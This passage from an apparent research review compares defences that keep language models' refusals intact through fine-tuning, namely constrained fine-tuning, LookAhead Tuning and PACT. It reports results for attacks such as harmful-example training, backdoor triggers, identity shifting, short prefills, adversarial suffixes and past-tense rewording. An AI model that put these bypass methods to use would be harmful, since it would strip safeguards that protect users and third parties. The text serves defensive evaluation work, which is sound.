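Constrained fine-tuning has a very large effect on the three attacks for both models. Qi and colleagues also compared it on Llama 2 with Vaccine, an earlier defence that tries to strengthen a model's safety before fine-tuning. With Vaccine, the ASR was still 87.3% after training on harmful examples and 78.2% after identity shifting, nearly the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

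The constrained models also gained most of the benefit of fine-tuning on the harmless tasks. The scores below are word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-1) for Samsum and SQL Create Context, and the percentage of correct answers for GSM8K.

| Task | Llama 2: original | Llama 2: ordinary | Llama 2: constrained | Gemma: original | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
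| Samsum | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| SQL Create Context | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

The constraint's clearest drawback is in maths, where Llama 2 lost about a quarter of its improvement from fine-tuning, although Gemma lost none. Qi and colleagues did not measure whether the constrained models refuse more harmless requests.

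### Which part of the method does the work

To check that the first five tokens matter, Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama 2 experiments with the same β at every position.

| β | ASR, harmful examples | ASR, identity shifting | ASR, backdoor with trigger | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 37.4% |
| 0.1 throughout | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 39.4% |
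| 0.5 throughout | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| 2 throughout | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The first two rows differ only in the settings for the first five tokens, but the ASR after training on harmful examples falls from 86.2% to 4.6%. This is good evidence that the refusal of direct requests depends on the opening tokens. Strongly constraining every token gives the lowest ASR but leaves the model's maths score far below the 25.5% it had before fine-tuning. PACT, Wang and colleagues' method, instead constrains selected tokens throughout the response.

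Constrained fine-tuning used a learning rate that rose gradually over the first ten steps, while the ordinary fine-tuning in the main comparison did not. The constraint needs this gradual start because the model being trained is identical to the original model at the first step, so every weight is 1 and the objective has the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning. A few large steps could then destroy the refusals before the constraint takes effect. Without the gradual start, the constrained model had an ASR of 29.1% after training on harmful examples and 69.6% after identity shifting.

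But a gradual start also protects ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, as the previous section described. On Samsum, adding the constraint to a gradual start lowered the ASR only from 3.8% to 3.2%. Without a gradual start, the ASR was 23.1% with the constraint and almost the same without it. On SQL Create Context, the constraint or a gradual start was enough on its own, and on GSM8K there was little damage to prevent.

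Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the safety improvement comes from the objective rather than the gradual start. That is right for the harmful examples and the backdoor, where a gradual start alone left the ASR at 89.4% and 80.5% respectively. For identity shifting, neither measure worked well alone, but together they brought the ASR down to 8.1%. On harmless data, their results give little reason to use the constraint instead of a standard learning-rate setting. The Gemma results can't show which is better, because ordinary fine-tuning on the harmless tasks barely raised its ASR.

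### What the tests leave open

The objective protects the first few tokens of a response, which are mostly what direct requests test. A low ASR on these requests therefore shows that the constraint worked as designed, but not how the model behaves once an attack such as prefilling gets it past those tokens.

Neither the paper nor its appendices report a jailbreak or prefilling test of a constrained model. Qi and colleagues tested prefilling, optimised suffixes, varied sampling settings and several other jailbreaks, but only on the original models and on a version of Llama 2 trained with recovery examples. In these examples, a response begins harmfully and then turns to refusal. They also applied constrained fine-tuning to the recovery-trained model, but tested it only for damage from fine-tuning. This combination had an ASR of 5.2% after fine-tuning on harmful examples and 12.7% with the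 backdoor trigger, and was not consistently better than the constraint alone.

Training on a harmful answer makes each token more probable given the harmful tokens before it, which is the situation that prefilling creates. The constraint hardly interferes with this after the fifth token. If a later token's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9, its weight at β = 0.1 is still about 0.95. A five-token prefill skips every position with a strong constraint, and the original Llama 2 already gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests under such a prefill. A constrained model trained on harmful examples would probably do no better and might do worse, even with an ASR of 4.6% on direct requests. This prediction is based on how the objective works and needs a prefilling test, which could prove it wrong. The prediction is much weaker for harmless data, where the later tokens teach the model to write summaries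 or solve maths problems.

The backdoor attack comes closest to a test under changed input, since the harmful requests are the same with and without the trigger. On Llama 2, the constrained model's ASR was 10.9% with the trigger and 1.9% without it, so the attack still had some effect. On Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 1.5%. The original models ignored the trigger, which became effective through the same training examples whose openings the objective constrained. The result therefore shows that the constraint largely prevented the models from learning a new weakness. A jailbreak prompt, however, exploits a weakness that the model may have had all along, or one that fine-tuning created without any example of that prompt in the data.

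Even the results on direct requests depend on how Qi and colleagues sampled the responses. By default, they drew each token only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 60% (a top-p of 0.6). If fine-tuning left a refusing first token with a probability of 0.65 and a compliant one with 0.3, the sampler would choose the refusing token every time, and the ASR would not reflect the compliant token's probability. The test with varied sampling settings, which the original Llama 2 often failed, would therefore have been informative on the constrained models too.

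The most important missing test depends on who controls the model. Constrained fine-tuning protects a model only if its trainer chooses to use it, so someone who downloads open weights and wants harmful answers can train without it. In a company's fine-tuning service, the company runs the training and the customer may control only the prompts afterwards. Jailbreak prompts are then a more realistic threat than prefilling, unless the service also lets users begin the response. *LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested constrained fine-tuning on Llama 2 with a jailbreak, and the next section covers that test.

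Some later work repeats the original figures without filling the gap. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) compares constrained fine-tuning with its own method on the three fine-tuning attacks. Its figures for constrained fine-tuning match those of Qi and colleagues down to the standard deviations, so they presumably come from the earlier paper and add no independent evidence.

*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) tested other protection methods by prefilling the fine-tuned models with increasing numbers of harmful tokens. The harmfulness score rose steadily for models trained with Lisa, which limits how far the weights drift. The paper's own method, AWARE, kept the score much lower, but a version that learned fixed refusal templates got worse faster as the prefill grew than one that learned refusals suited to the context. Protection methods can thus differ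 considerably in how much safety they preserve beyond the opening of a response.

### Scoring the whole response

A judge has to score the whole response, because an intact opening can be misleading. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fine-tuned model can open with a refusal and then give a harmful answer.

*INSEP* (2026) describes a keyword rule that looks for 23 refusal phrases in the first 150 characters of a reply, although the paper scores harm with a separate classifier. If such a rule were the only measure of safety after constrained fine-tuning, it would check almost exactly the part of the response that the method protects and miss any harmful content later in the reply.

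A model judge can misclassify responses even when it reads the full text. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that an existing refusal judge counted partial refusals as refusals, along with refusals followed by general information on the harmful topic. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions so that citing a policy and then providing the content no longer counts as a refusal.

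Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge both the request and the model's output, so their low attack success rates (ASRs) don't result from judging only the opening. However, they counted an attack as successful only if the response received the highest harmfulness score, 5. A response that began with a refusal and then gave some harmful help could have scored 4 and counted as safe.

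## LookAhead Tuning: one model tested with direct requests and with a jailbreak

Liu and colleagues compared their own method, LookAhead Tuning, with constrained fine-tuning by attacking models trained with each. The original work on constrained fine-tuning had not included such an attack. They ran the same two tests, one with direct requests and one with a jailbreak, on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, an ordinarily fine-tuned copy and several protected copies. Because they also attacked the original model, the results show how much of its resistance each method preserved.

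### Previewing the start of the answer

LookAhead Tuning changes only the training data. Each training question gets an extra sentence giving the start of the answer. In one version, the sentence quotes the first six tokens of the real answer, and the answer itself is unchanged. For example, a maths problem about somebody's reading speed ends with a sentence saying that the answer begins "In one hour, there are". In the other version, the sentence gives a stock phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", and the same phrase is added before the real answer. After training, users send their questions without the extra sentence.

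A model that has just read the opening of an answer can copy it, so it gives those tokens a high probability. Training then changes its predictions for them much less, and most of the learning happens later in the answer. If a preview raises the first token's probability from 0.05 to 0.9, the gradient on that token's logit falls from 0.95 to 0.10 of its maximum. The stock phrase also moves the real answer back, so its unfamiliar first words no longer come at the start of the response.

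Liu and colleagues describe this as an implicit form of constrained fine-tuning, with a strong constraint on the early tokens and none on the rest. The two methods are only loosely alike, because constrained fine-tuning weakens the training signal for a token once its probability has risen far enough, whereas a preview only makes that signal small at the start. Liu and colleagues trained only on harmless data, so their results don't show whether previews would help against a customer who wants to remove the refusals.

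Two further experiments fit the explanation. Previewing more tokens of the real answer made the model safer on both tests but somewhat worse at the task. Replacing the stock phrase with a string of random letters made the results only slightly worse, so the phrase seems to work because the model can predict it, regardless of its meaning. However, every training question contained a preview and the test requests did not, so the model may have learned some of its new behaviour only for questions with previews. That would also protect its refusals, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

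The method is cheap. It needed 2.2% more computation than ordinary fine-tuning with real tokens and 3.9% more with the stock phrase.

### The attack behind the "jailbreak safe rate"

Liu and colleagues report a "raw safe rate" for direct requests and a "jailbreak safe rate" under attack. The second term is easy to misread because *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) had used it for a different attack. In that paper, Yang, Pang and colleagues added adversarial suffixes to AdvBench requests and looked for refusal phrases in the replies.

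The jailbreak attack in the LookAhead experiments is a very short prefill. According to the appendix, the responses start with three predefined tokens, taken from harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote to the HEx-PHI requests. The "jailbreak safe rate" is the safe rate under this prefill. As before, a response counted as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top grade of 5.

This is a fairly mild test. The original model gave harmful answers to 9.7% of the requests under it, compared with 42.1% when Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens on the same model. The two additional tokens may explain much of the difference, but Liu and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, while Qi and colleagues sampled.

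### Safe rates under the two tests

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model for three passes over either GSM8K (maths problems) or Samsum (dialogue summaries). They compared their method with constrained fine-tuning and with self-distillation, which Yang and colleagues proposed. In self-distillation, the original model rewrites every training answer in its own words and is then fine-tuned on the rewritten versions. The table gives safe rates in per cent, accuracy on GSM8K, and word overlap with the reference summary (ROUGE-1) on Samsum.

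| Model | GSM8K: direct | GSM8K: prefilling | GSM8K: task | Samsum: direct | Samsum: prefilling | Samsum: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.39 | 90.30 | 26.69 | 99.39 | 90.30 | 25.07 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.67 | 46.97 | 42.91 | 69.09 | 30.61 | 52.74 |
| Self-distillation | 96.06 | 61.21 | 34.32 | 92.73 | 52.73 | 30.89 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 98.79 | 50.30 | 35.56 | 69.70 | 36.06 | 50.06 |
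| LookAhead, real tokens | 98.48 | 60.61 | 38.21 | 94.85 | 49.39 | 51.08 |
| LookAhead, stock phrase | 99.39 | 62.42 | 40.79 | 96.67 | 56.67 | 51.69 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems, with no protection method, lowered the safe rate by 2.72 points on direct requests (nine of the 330 requests) and by 43.33 points under prefilling (143 requests). Testing with direct requests alone would therefore have missed most of the damage. The damage also extended past the first three tokens of the response, since the prefill had fixed those tokens for every model.

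After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model protected by LookAhead Tuning with the stock phrase has the same safe rate on direct requests as the original model, 99.39%. Under prefilling, the method recovers 15.45 points (62.42 − 46.97) of the 43.33 lost, or 36%. The protected model gave harmful answers to 124 prefilled requests, compared with 32 for the original model. Reporting only the direct rate could therefore have made the model's safety look fully preserved.

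The same calculation for every method gives the share of the lost safety that it recovered:

| Method | GSM8K: direct | GSM8K: prefilling | Samsum: direct | Samsum: prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | −22% | 33% | 78% | 37% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 78% | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| LookAhead, real tokens | 67% | 31% | 85% | 31% |
| LookAhead, stock phrase | 100% | 36% | 91% | 44% |

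The GSM8K percentages for direct requests are based on only nine requests, so one or two different answers would change them a lot. Samsum shows a similar result and is the better test, because ordinary fine-tuning there reduced the number of safe answers to direct requests by 100. With the stock phrase, LookAhead Tuning recovered 91% of the loss on direct requests and 44% under prefilling. The tuned model still gave harmful answers to 143 requests under prefilling, 111 more than the original model.

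Under prefilling, no method recovered even half of the safety that ordinary fine-tuning had removed. But all the protected models resisted the attack better than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones, so the improvement on direct requests wasn't purely superficial.

### How the ranking changes

The two tests also rank the methods differently. On GSM8K, self-distillation scores 0.61 points below ordinary fine-tuning on direct requests and 14.24 points above it under prefilling. The first gap is only two requests, too few to count as a difference, while the second is 47. Someone choosing a method from the direct results would have rejected self-distillation as useless, although it protected the model against prefilling about as well as LookAhead Tuning did.

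Constrained fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern. On GSM8K it gave nine fewer harmful answers than self-distillation to direct requests, but 36 more under prefilling.

The best methods' prefilling results are too close to rank. On GSM8K, self-distillation and the two versions of LookAhead Tuning are within six requests of one another. Every safe rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 330, which suggests that each came from a single training run. Such scores can vary so much with the random seed that even the 13-request gap between the stock phrase and self-distillation on Samsum may not mean much.

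LookAhead Tuning has a clearer advantage in task scores. With the stock phrase, it reached 40.79% on GSM8K, against 34.32% for self-distillation, which also barely improved on the original model on Samsum. Some of the Samsum gap may come from the metric, since a model trained on its own rewordings will share fewer words with the reference summaries. Still, a model that has learned less of the task has probably changed less, which would help it keep its refusals.

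### Constrained fine-tuning under prefilling

Constrained fine-tuning protects the first five tokens, so a prefill of three tokens skips most of the protected positions. The GSM8K results are roughly as expected. The constrained model's safe rate was 98.79% on direct requests, close to the original model's, but 50.30% under prefilling. The prefilling rate was only 3.33 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning and 40 points lower than the original model's.

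On Samsum, however, the retest did not reproduce the published benefit even for direct requests. Here are the direct results from both papers, converted to attack success rates (ASRs):

| Training data | Qi and colleagues: ordinary | Qi and colleagues: constrained | Liu and colleagues: ordinary | Liu and colleagues: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 30.9% | 30.3% |

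A likely cause is that the learning rate was not raised gradually at the start of training. In the original experiments, the constraint made almost no difference on Samsum without this gradual start. Liu and colleagues list their learning rate, batch size and optimiser settings but don't mention one, and their results show the same pattern. Their formula for the constrained objective also has a sign error and, taken literally, would reward the model for making a token more probable than it originally was. This may be only a slip in the text, but it leaves unclear exactly what they ran.

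The Samsum row is therefore weak evidence against constrained fine-tuning. The GSM8K row is stronger evidence because its result on direct requests roughly matches the published one, although the lack of a gradual start could have hurt the prefilling result there too.

The same omission would affect how to read the LookAhead Tuning results. With the stock phrase, the method's ASR on direct requests after training on Samsum was 3.3%, barely below the 3.8% from ordinary fine-tuning with a gradual start in the original experiments. If Liu and colleagues did train without a gradual start, a standard training setting might have provided most of their method's benefit on direct requests. Neither paper tested whether a gradual start also helps under prefilling, so it would be an obvious baseline for a replication.

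### Which tokens moved

Liu and colleagues tested whether previews protect the opening of a response by measuring the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and the original on responses to the HEx-PHI requests. LookAhead Tuning produced much lower divergence than ordinary fine-tuning at the second and fourth tokens, but similar divergence to the baselines at the sixth and eighth. The method thus kept the model close to the original for only about four tokens.

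This fits the gap between the two tests. With a direct request, the protected model starts generating at the first token, where it differs very little from the original. A three-token prefill skips most of the protected stretch and leaves roughly one token at which the model is still unusually close to the original. That token can matter a good deal, because a model that starts to refuse at the fourth token will often go on refusing. This may explain the recovered 36% and 44%. If so, a prefill of five or more tokens should remove most of the benefit.

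Protecting the first few tokens is evidently not the only way to preserve some resistance to prefilling, and it may not be the best one. Constrained fine-tuning is also meant to keep the fourth and fifth tokens from changing, yet it gained very little under prefilling. Self-distillation gives the opening no special treatment and did about as well as LookAhead Tuning. It rewrites the whole answer as text that the original model is likely to produce, so it may reduce the drift at every position.

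Testing several prefill lengths, as *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* did for other protection methods, would help to decide between these explanations.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding affects both columns of the comparison. Suppose that after the prefill, the original model gives a refusing token a probability of 0.55 and a compliant one 0.45, and that fine-tuning swaps the two. Under greedy decoding, the model goes from always refusing to always complying. With sampling, it would choose the compliant token only ten percentage points more often. If many requests are close to this threshold, the 43-point fall on GSM8K overstates how far the probabilities moved.

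For direct requests, greedy decoding can hide a weakness, just as the restricted sampling in the previous section can. The protected model could match the original's score and still be much more likely to comply with a harmful request when sampled repeatedly.

### Other attacks and other models

Liu and colleagues leave other architectures and attacks to future work, so the evidence on LookAhead Tuning comes from one model released in 2023 and one attack. The self-distillation paper by Yang and colleagues offers a partial check on whether the pattern is more general. They fine-tuned three models, mostly with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones, and tested them with direct requests and with fixed adversarial suffixes. Each cell gives the safe rate for direct requests, followed by the safe rate with a suffix.

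| Model and training data | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 99.81 / 88.85 | 82.12 / 54.81 | 87.12 / 65.58 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 99.81 / 88.85 | 86.54 / 52.69 | 96.15 / 86.15 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 99.81 / 88.85 | 81.73 / 26.54 | 96.35 / 72.69 |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 99.81 / 98.85 | 94.42 / 88.27 | 97.31 / 94.42 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenFunctions | 95.58 / 94.81 | 88.85 / 79.81 | 92.12 / 96.15 |

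In every row, ordinary fine-tuning reduced safety more under attack than on direct requests. The difference was largest for Dolly, where the safe rate fell by 18 points on direct requests and by 62 with a suffix. Training all of the 7B model's weights on GSM8K, rather than using LoRA, lowered the safe rate with a suffix further, to 37.31%, and self-distillation raised it to 63.46%.

Self-distillation recovered about as much of the lost safety under attack as on direct requests, and sometimes more. With Alpaca, it recovered 72% of the loss on direct requests and 93% of the loss with a suffix. With Dolly, it recovered 81% and 74%. So a defense doesn't always recover less safety under attack, and the gap that Liu and colleagues found may depend on prefilling, which skips the tokens that their method protects.

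But the suffix test is also weaker, because Yang and colleagues used fixed suffixes. An attacker who optimised a new suffix for each fine-tuned model might do much better. The fixed suffixes lowered the original Llama-3-8B's safe rate by less than one percentage point, so the apparent full recovery to 96.15% is not strong evidence of robustness. Keyword matching adds to the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues list the single set of requests and the fixed suffixes as limitations.

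## PACT: three sets of direct requests, and the effect of rewording

Constrained fine-tuning and LookAhead Tuning protect the first positions of a response. PACT (Wang et al., KDD 2026) protects particular tokens wherever they occur, so it could in principle preserve refusals beyond the opening. Wang and colleagues tested it only with plainly worded requests from three collections. The same model can look fairly safe on one collection and very unsafe on another. If refusal depends that much on the choice of requests, it may also depend on their wording.

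### How PACT chooses and protects its tokens

Wang and colleagues let a safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer a set of harmful requests. They then run each answer through both this model and its base model. For every token v in the vocabulary and every position t, they compute

Δₜ(v) = P_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and the y's are the answer so far. The average of Δₜ(v) over all positions and requests gives each token a score d(v), and the 50 tokens with the highest scores are the "safety tokens". For Qwen, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and a comma. These are mostly common words, so the list captures how refusals are phrased more than any concept of harm. Each model gets its own list.

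To test whether the safety tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed the tokens' scores during generation in the base model. Adding 5 to each score (which multiplies a token's odds against the unboosted tokens by about 148) cut the ASR on JailbreakBench from 33.5% to 0.5%. Boosting random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the safety tokens raised the ASR only to 41.5%, so most responses still counted as safe without them. Boosting the tokens is therefore enough to produce refusals, but the experiment doesn't show that a safety-trained model needs them.

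PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss during fine-tuning. At each position of a training answer, it takes the original model's probabilities for the safety tokens, multiplies each by d(v) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The penalty is three times the KL divergence between this reference distribution and the fine-tuned model's distribution over the same tokens, averaged over positions.

The weighting pushes the model towards the tokens most typical of refusals, as well as preserving the original model's behaviour. Suppose the original model gives two safety tokens a probability of 0.3 each, and their weights are 0.20 and 0.05. The reference distribution is then 0.8 and 0.2, while the model's own rescaled distribution is 0.5 and 0.5, so the penalty is positive before any training. This may be why some PACT models refuse more than the original.

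The reference needs a correction when the training data contain harmful answers. The original model then has to predict each token after a harmful opening, just as it does under prefilling, and its tendency to refuse may already have faded. PACT therefore runs the original model a second time without the request, so that it sees only the answer so far, and mixes the two sets of scores. The second set's share is

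cₜ = σ(I_ft − I_post),

where I is the fraction of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. I_ft comes from the model in training and I_post from the original model without the request. Wang and colleagues treat a high value, with the probability spread over many tokens, as a sign of an uncertain refusal. With 50 tokens, the share starts between about 27% and 73%.

After the first N positions, the share decays exponentially. Wang and colleagues argue that harmful openings distort the reference mainly at early positions, and that refusals usually appear within the first five to ten tokens. Safety was similar for any N from 8 to 128. As the share decays, PACT relies more on the original model's predictions given the request and the harmful text so far. If that model no longer refuses by then, PACT has little refusal to preserve, even though it constrains tokens throughout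 the response.

### Results with 10% harmful training data

The training set in the main experiments has 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful examples from AdvBench. The table shows results for models trained on GSM8K. The baselines include SafeLoRA and AsFT, which penalises weight changes that leave a region associated with safety. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses, and all figures are percentages.

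| Model and method | GSM8K accuracy | ASR, StrongREJECT | ASR, JailbreakBench | ASR, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: original | 56.56 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.65 | 71.25 | 52.50 | 94.50 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 55.95 | 10.92 | 30.50 | 80.00 |
| SafeLoRA | 73.69 | 15.65 | 20.00 | 44.50 |
| AsFT | 80.50 | 9.27 | 28.00 | 48.00 |
| PACT | 80.89 | 9.27 | 11.00 | 29.50 |
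| Llama-3.1-8B: original | 73.39 | 0.32 | 3.00 | 9.50 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.59 | 81.47 | 51.00 | 87.00 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 77.56 | 61.34 | 38.35 | 78.50 |
| SafeLoRA | 72.86 | 0.32 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| AsFT | 78.09 | 97.76 | 54.50 | 95.00 |
| PACT | 75.82 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

PACT prevents most of the damage while the model still learns the task. Wang and colleagues say the resulting model is almost as safe as the original. This is true for Llama, but Qwen's ASR on HarmBench is about four times the original's after training on GSM8K. After training on two text-classification tasks, it is still 20.5% (SST-2) and 13.5% (AG News).

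The experiments provide little evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data. Ordinary fine-tuning on AG News without any harmful examples left the ASR on StrongREJECT at 1.28%, slightly below the original 1.60%. PACT scored 0.96%, and Wang and colleagues interpret this as PACT reducing a risk from fine-tuning itself. But StrongREJECT has 313 requests, so PACT and ordinary fine-tuning differ by only one request.

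An ablation on Qwen and AG News adds the parts of PACT one at a time, again with 10% harmful data:

| Version | Accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the whole vocabulary | 89.30 | 36.74 | 35.00 | 73.00 |
| Safety tokens only | 88.50 | 25.88 | 28.00 | 69.00 |
| Plus weights | 89.20 | 18.85 | 23.50 | 51.50 |
| Plus reference without the request | 88.70 | 6.71 | 5.50 | 10.50 |
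| Plus decay after early positions | 89.10 | 5.75 | 9.00 | 13.50 |

Restricting the penalty to a few tokens, the idea behind PACT's name, lowered the ASR on HarmBench by only 4 points, while using the reference without the request lowered it by 41. No version combines this reference with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, so PACT may not need its small set of tokens. Concentrating the calibration on early positions lowered the ASR slightly on StrongREJECT but raised it on the other two collections.

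Wang and colleagues describe the test inputs as harmful prompts from the three benchmarks, and report no tests with jailbreak prompts, prefilling or several turns. In two further experiments, they added persuasive jailbreak prompts to the training data and then ran the same three benchmarks. The ASR on HarmBench was 1.5% with PACT and 95.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that PACT can withstand worse training data, but not how a PACT model responds when a user sends a persuasive jailbreak prompt.

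### Why the three collections disagree

After constrained fine-tuning on GSM8K, the Qwen model has an ASR of 10.92% on StrongREJECT and 80.00% on HarmBench. A tester would call the model damaged but mostly safe after using only StrongREJECT, but would conclude that the protection had failed after using only HarmBench. The ranking of the methods also depends on the request set. Constrained fine-tuning has a lower ASR than SafeLoRA on StrongREJECT but a much higher one on HarmBench, while PACT and AsFT tie on StrongREJECT but differ by 18.5 points on HarmBench.

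The collections contain different requests, so the gap doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. The same judge scored both. Wang and colleagues also tried a second judge on the original Llama-3.1-8B and several protected versions, and the original model's scores changed by 2 to 8 points. They didn't include constrained fine-tuning in that check, but a shift of this size would explain little of a 69-point gap. Response length might also matter, for example if longer answers give the judge more to object to, but the paper doesn't report lengths.

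The content of the requests is a more likely explanation. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and measured an ASR of 0.26% on AdvBench but 11.00% on DirectHarm4, their own set of 400 requests. Both sets phrase their requests as direct commands, and the same judge scored them. The researchers chose DirectHarm4's four categories because fine-tuned models often failed on them, so the choice of topics can greatly change how much of the same damage a test detects.

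But content alone doesn't explain why the gap widens so much under protection. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen's two scores are only 23 points apart. Llama-3.1-8B shows a similarly wide gap when Wang and colleagues simply add 500 safe examples to the AG News data, scoring 15.65% on StrongREJECT and 84.50% on HarmBench. The original models mostly refuse StrongREJECT's requests more reliably than HarmBench's, so perhaps they refuse them by a wider margin. Partial protection could then preserve those refusals but not the weaker ones on HarmBench. Nobody has measured these margins for these models.

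The JailbreakBench column seems to have a different problem, which is that its ASR may count harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The ASR never exceeds 54.5% in the main results, even for models that score 95% on HarmBench. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and all but one of the scores are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 prompts. A model that answered all 200 would score about 50%, or more if the judge flagged some harmless answers by mistake. Wang and colleagues don't say that they included the harmless requests, but this would explain well why the scores stop near 50%. If they did, the true ASR on the harmful requests could be up to twice the printed figure. For PACT on Qwen, that would be as much as 22% instead of 11%.

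These results are much less favourable to constrained fine-tuning than those of Qi and colleagues. The models, data and test requests all differ, and Wang and colleagues don't mention the gradual rise in learning rate that the constraint needs. However, *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports a similar finding with another set-up. Ordinary fine-tuning of five models on 300 harmful examples raised the ASR above 96%, and constrained fine-tuning gave only partial protection. The paper tests its own method on five collections of requests, which is a useful check across different content but doesn't test the effect of rewording.

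### The same request in other words

The best-known rewording result concerns tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench into questions about the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt got a harmful answer. GPT-4o's ASR rose from 1% to 88%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0% to 53% and Llama-3-8B's from 0% to 27%. Part of the increase came from repeated attempts, but GPT-4o's ASR was already 57% with one attempt. With a stricter judge, GPT-4o's ASR for 20 attempts was 65%.

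These models are two years old, and rewording a request as a question about the past may also slightly change what is being requested. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, controlled more carefully for changes in meaning. They put 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase made by machine-translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. A judge model checked that the reworded requests kept their intent, and five models received identical texts.

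Paraphrasing alone barely changed the averages. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 5.4% of the original requests and 7.0% of the paraphrases, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 18.9% to 13.8%. But the wording did affect which requests got unsafe answers. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of requests got an unsafe answer in the original wording, and 27.8% got one in at least one wording, including the original.

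Zhou and colleagues also sent two of the models the original wording five times, at the lowest-randomness setting. None of the 370 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one, so chance can't explain the extra failures in those models. Rewording also made the models refuse between 6% and 18% of the harmless XSTest prompts they had answered before, so it seems to change individual decisions in both directions.

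*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares 100 StrongREJECT requests with machine-written paraphrases, using the most harmful of several paraphrases for each request. It samples 100 responses per wording. With the paraphrases, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A typical paraphrase would produce a smaller increase, but a persistent attacker would also try many wordings and keep the one that works.

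None of these three experiments starts from a user's fine-tuned model. They show that the original model may already be sensitive to wording, so a low ASR on direct requests is weak evidence of how a protected model will respond to the same requests worded differently.

### Templates and unfamiliar formats after fine-tuning

Lyu and colleagues come closest to testing rewording after fine-tuning. They varied the prompt template, the fixed text around a user's message, which may include a safety prompt. Fine-tuning damaged safety most when the test used the same template as training. Llama 2 trained on GSM8K with a safety prompt had an ASR of 15.75% on DirectHarm4 when tested with that prompt, compared with 1.83% when it was trained without the prompt and tested with it. The requests were the same, so part of the damage depended on the format of the training data.

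They recommend leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it afterwards. This helps a company that controls the template, but users of open weights can remove the prompt. For that reason, when Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) restore a model's safety in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, they train with a safety prompt and test without one.

Lyu and colleagues also tried to protect safety by adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses to the maths data. They tested the resulting models on DirectHarm4 and on GSM-Danger, a set of 100 prompts that begin like maths problems and end with a harmful request. The table gives the ASR when training and testing used the same template.

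| Template | DirectHarm4: original | Ordinary | With safety examples | GSM-Danger: original | Ordinary | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat markers only | 2.75% | 11.00% | 0.25% | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| With Alpaca's instructions | 4.75% | 46.42% | 1.25% | 4% | 41% | 13% |
| With Llama's safety prompt | 0.75% | 15.75% | 2.50% | 0% | 38% | 12% |

On direct requests, the safety examples brought the ASR below the original model's in two cases and close to it in the third. On GSM-Danger, all three protected models were still 9 to 12 points worse than the original. The safety examples were mostly single commands, much like those in DirectHarm4, so the protection worked best on requests that resembled them.

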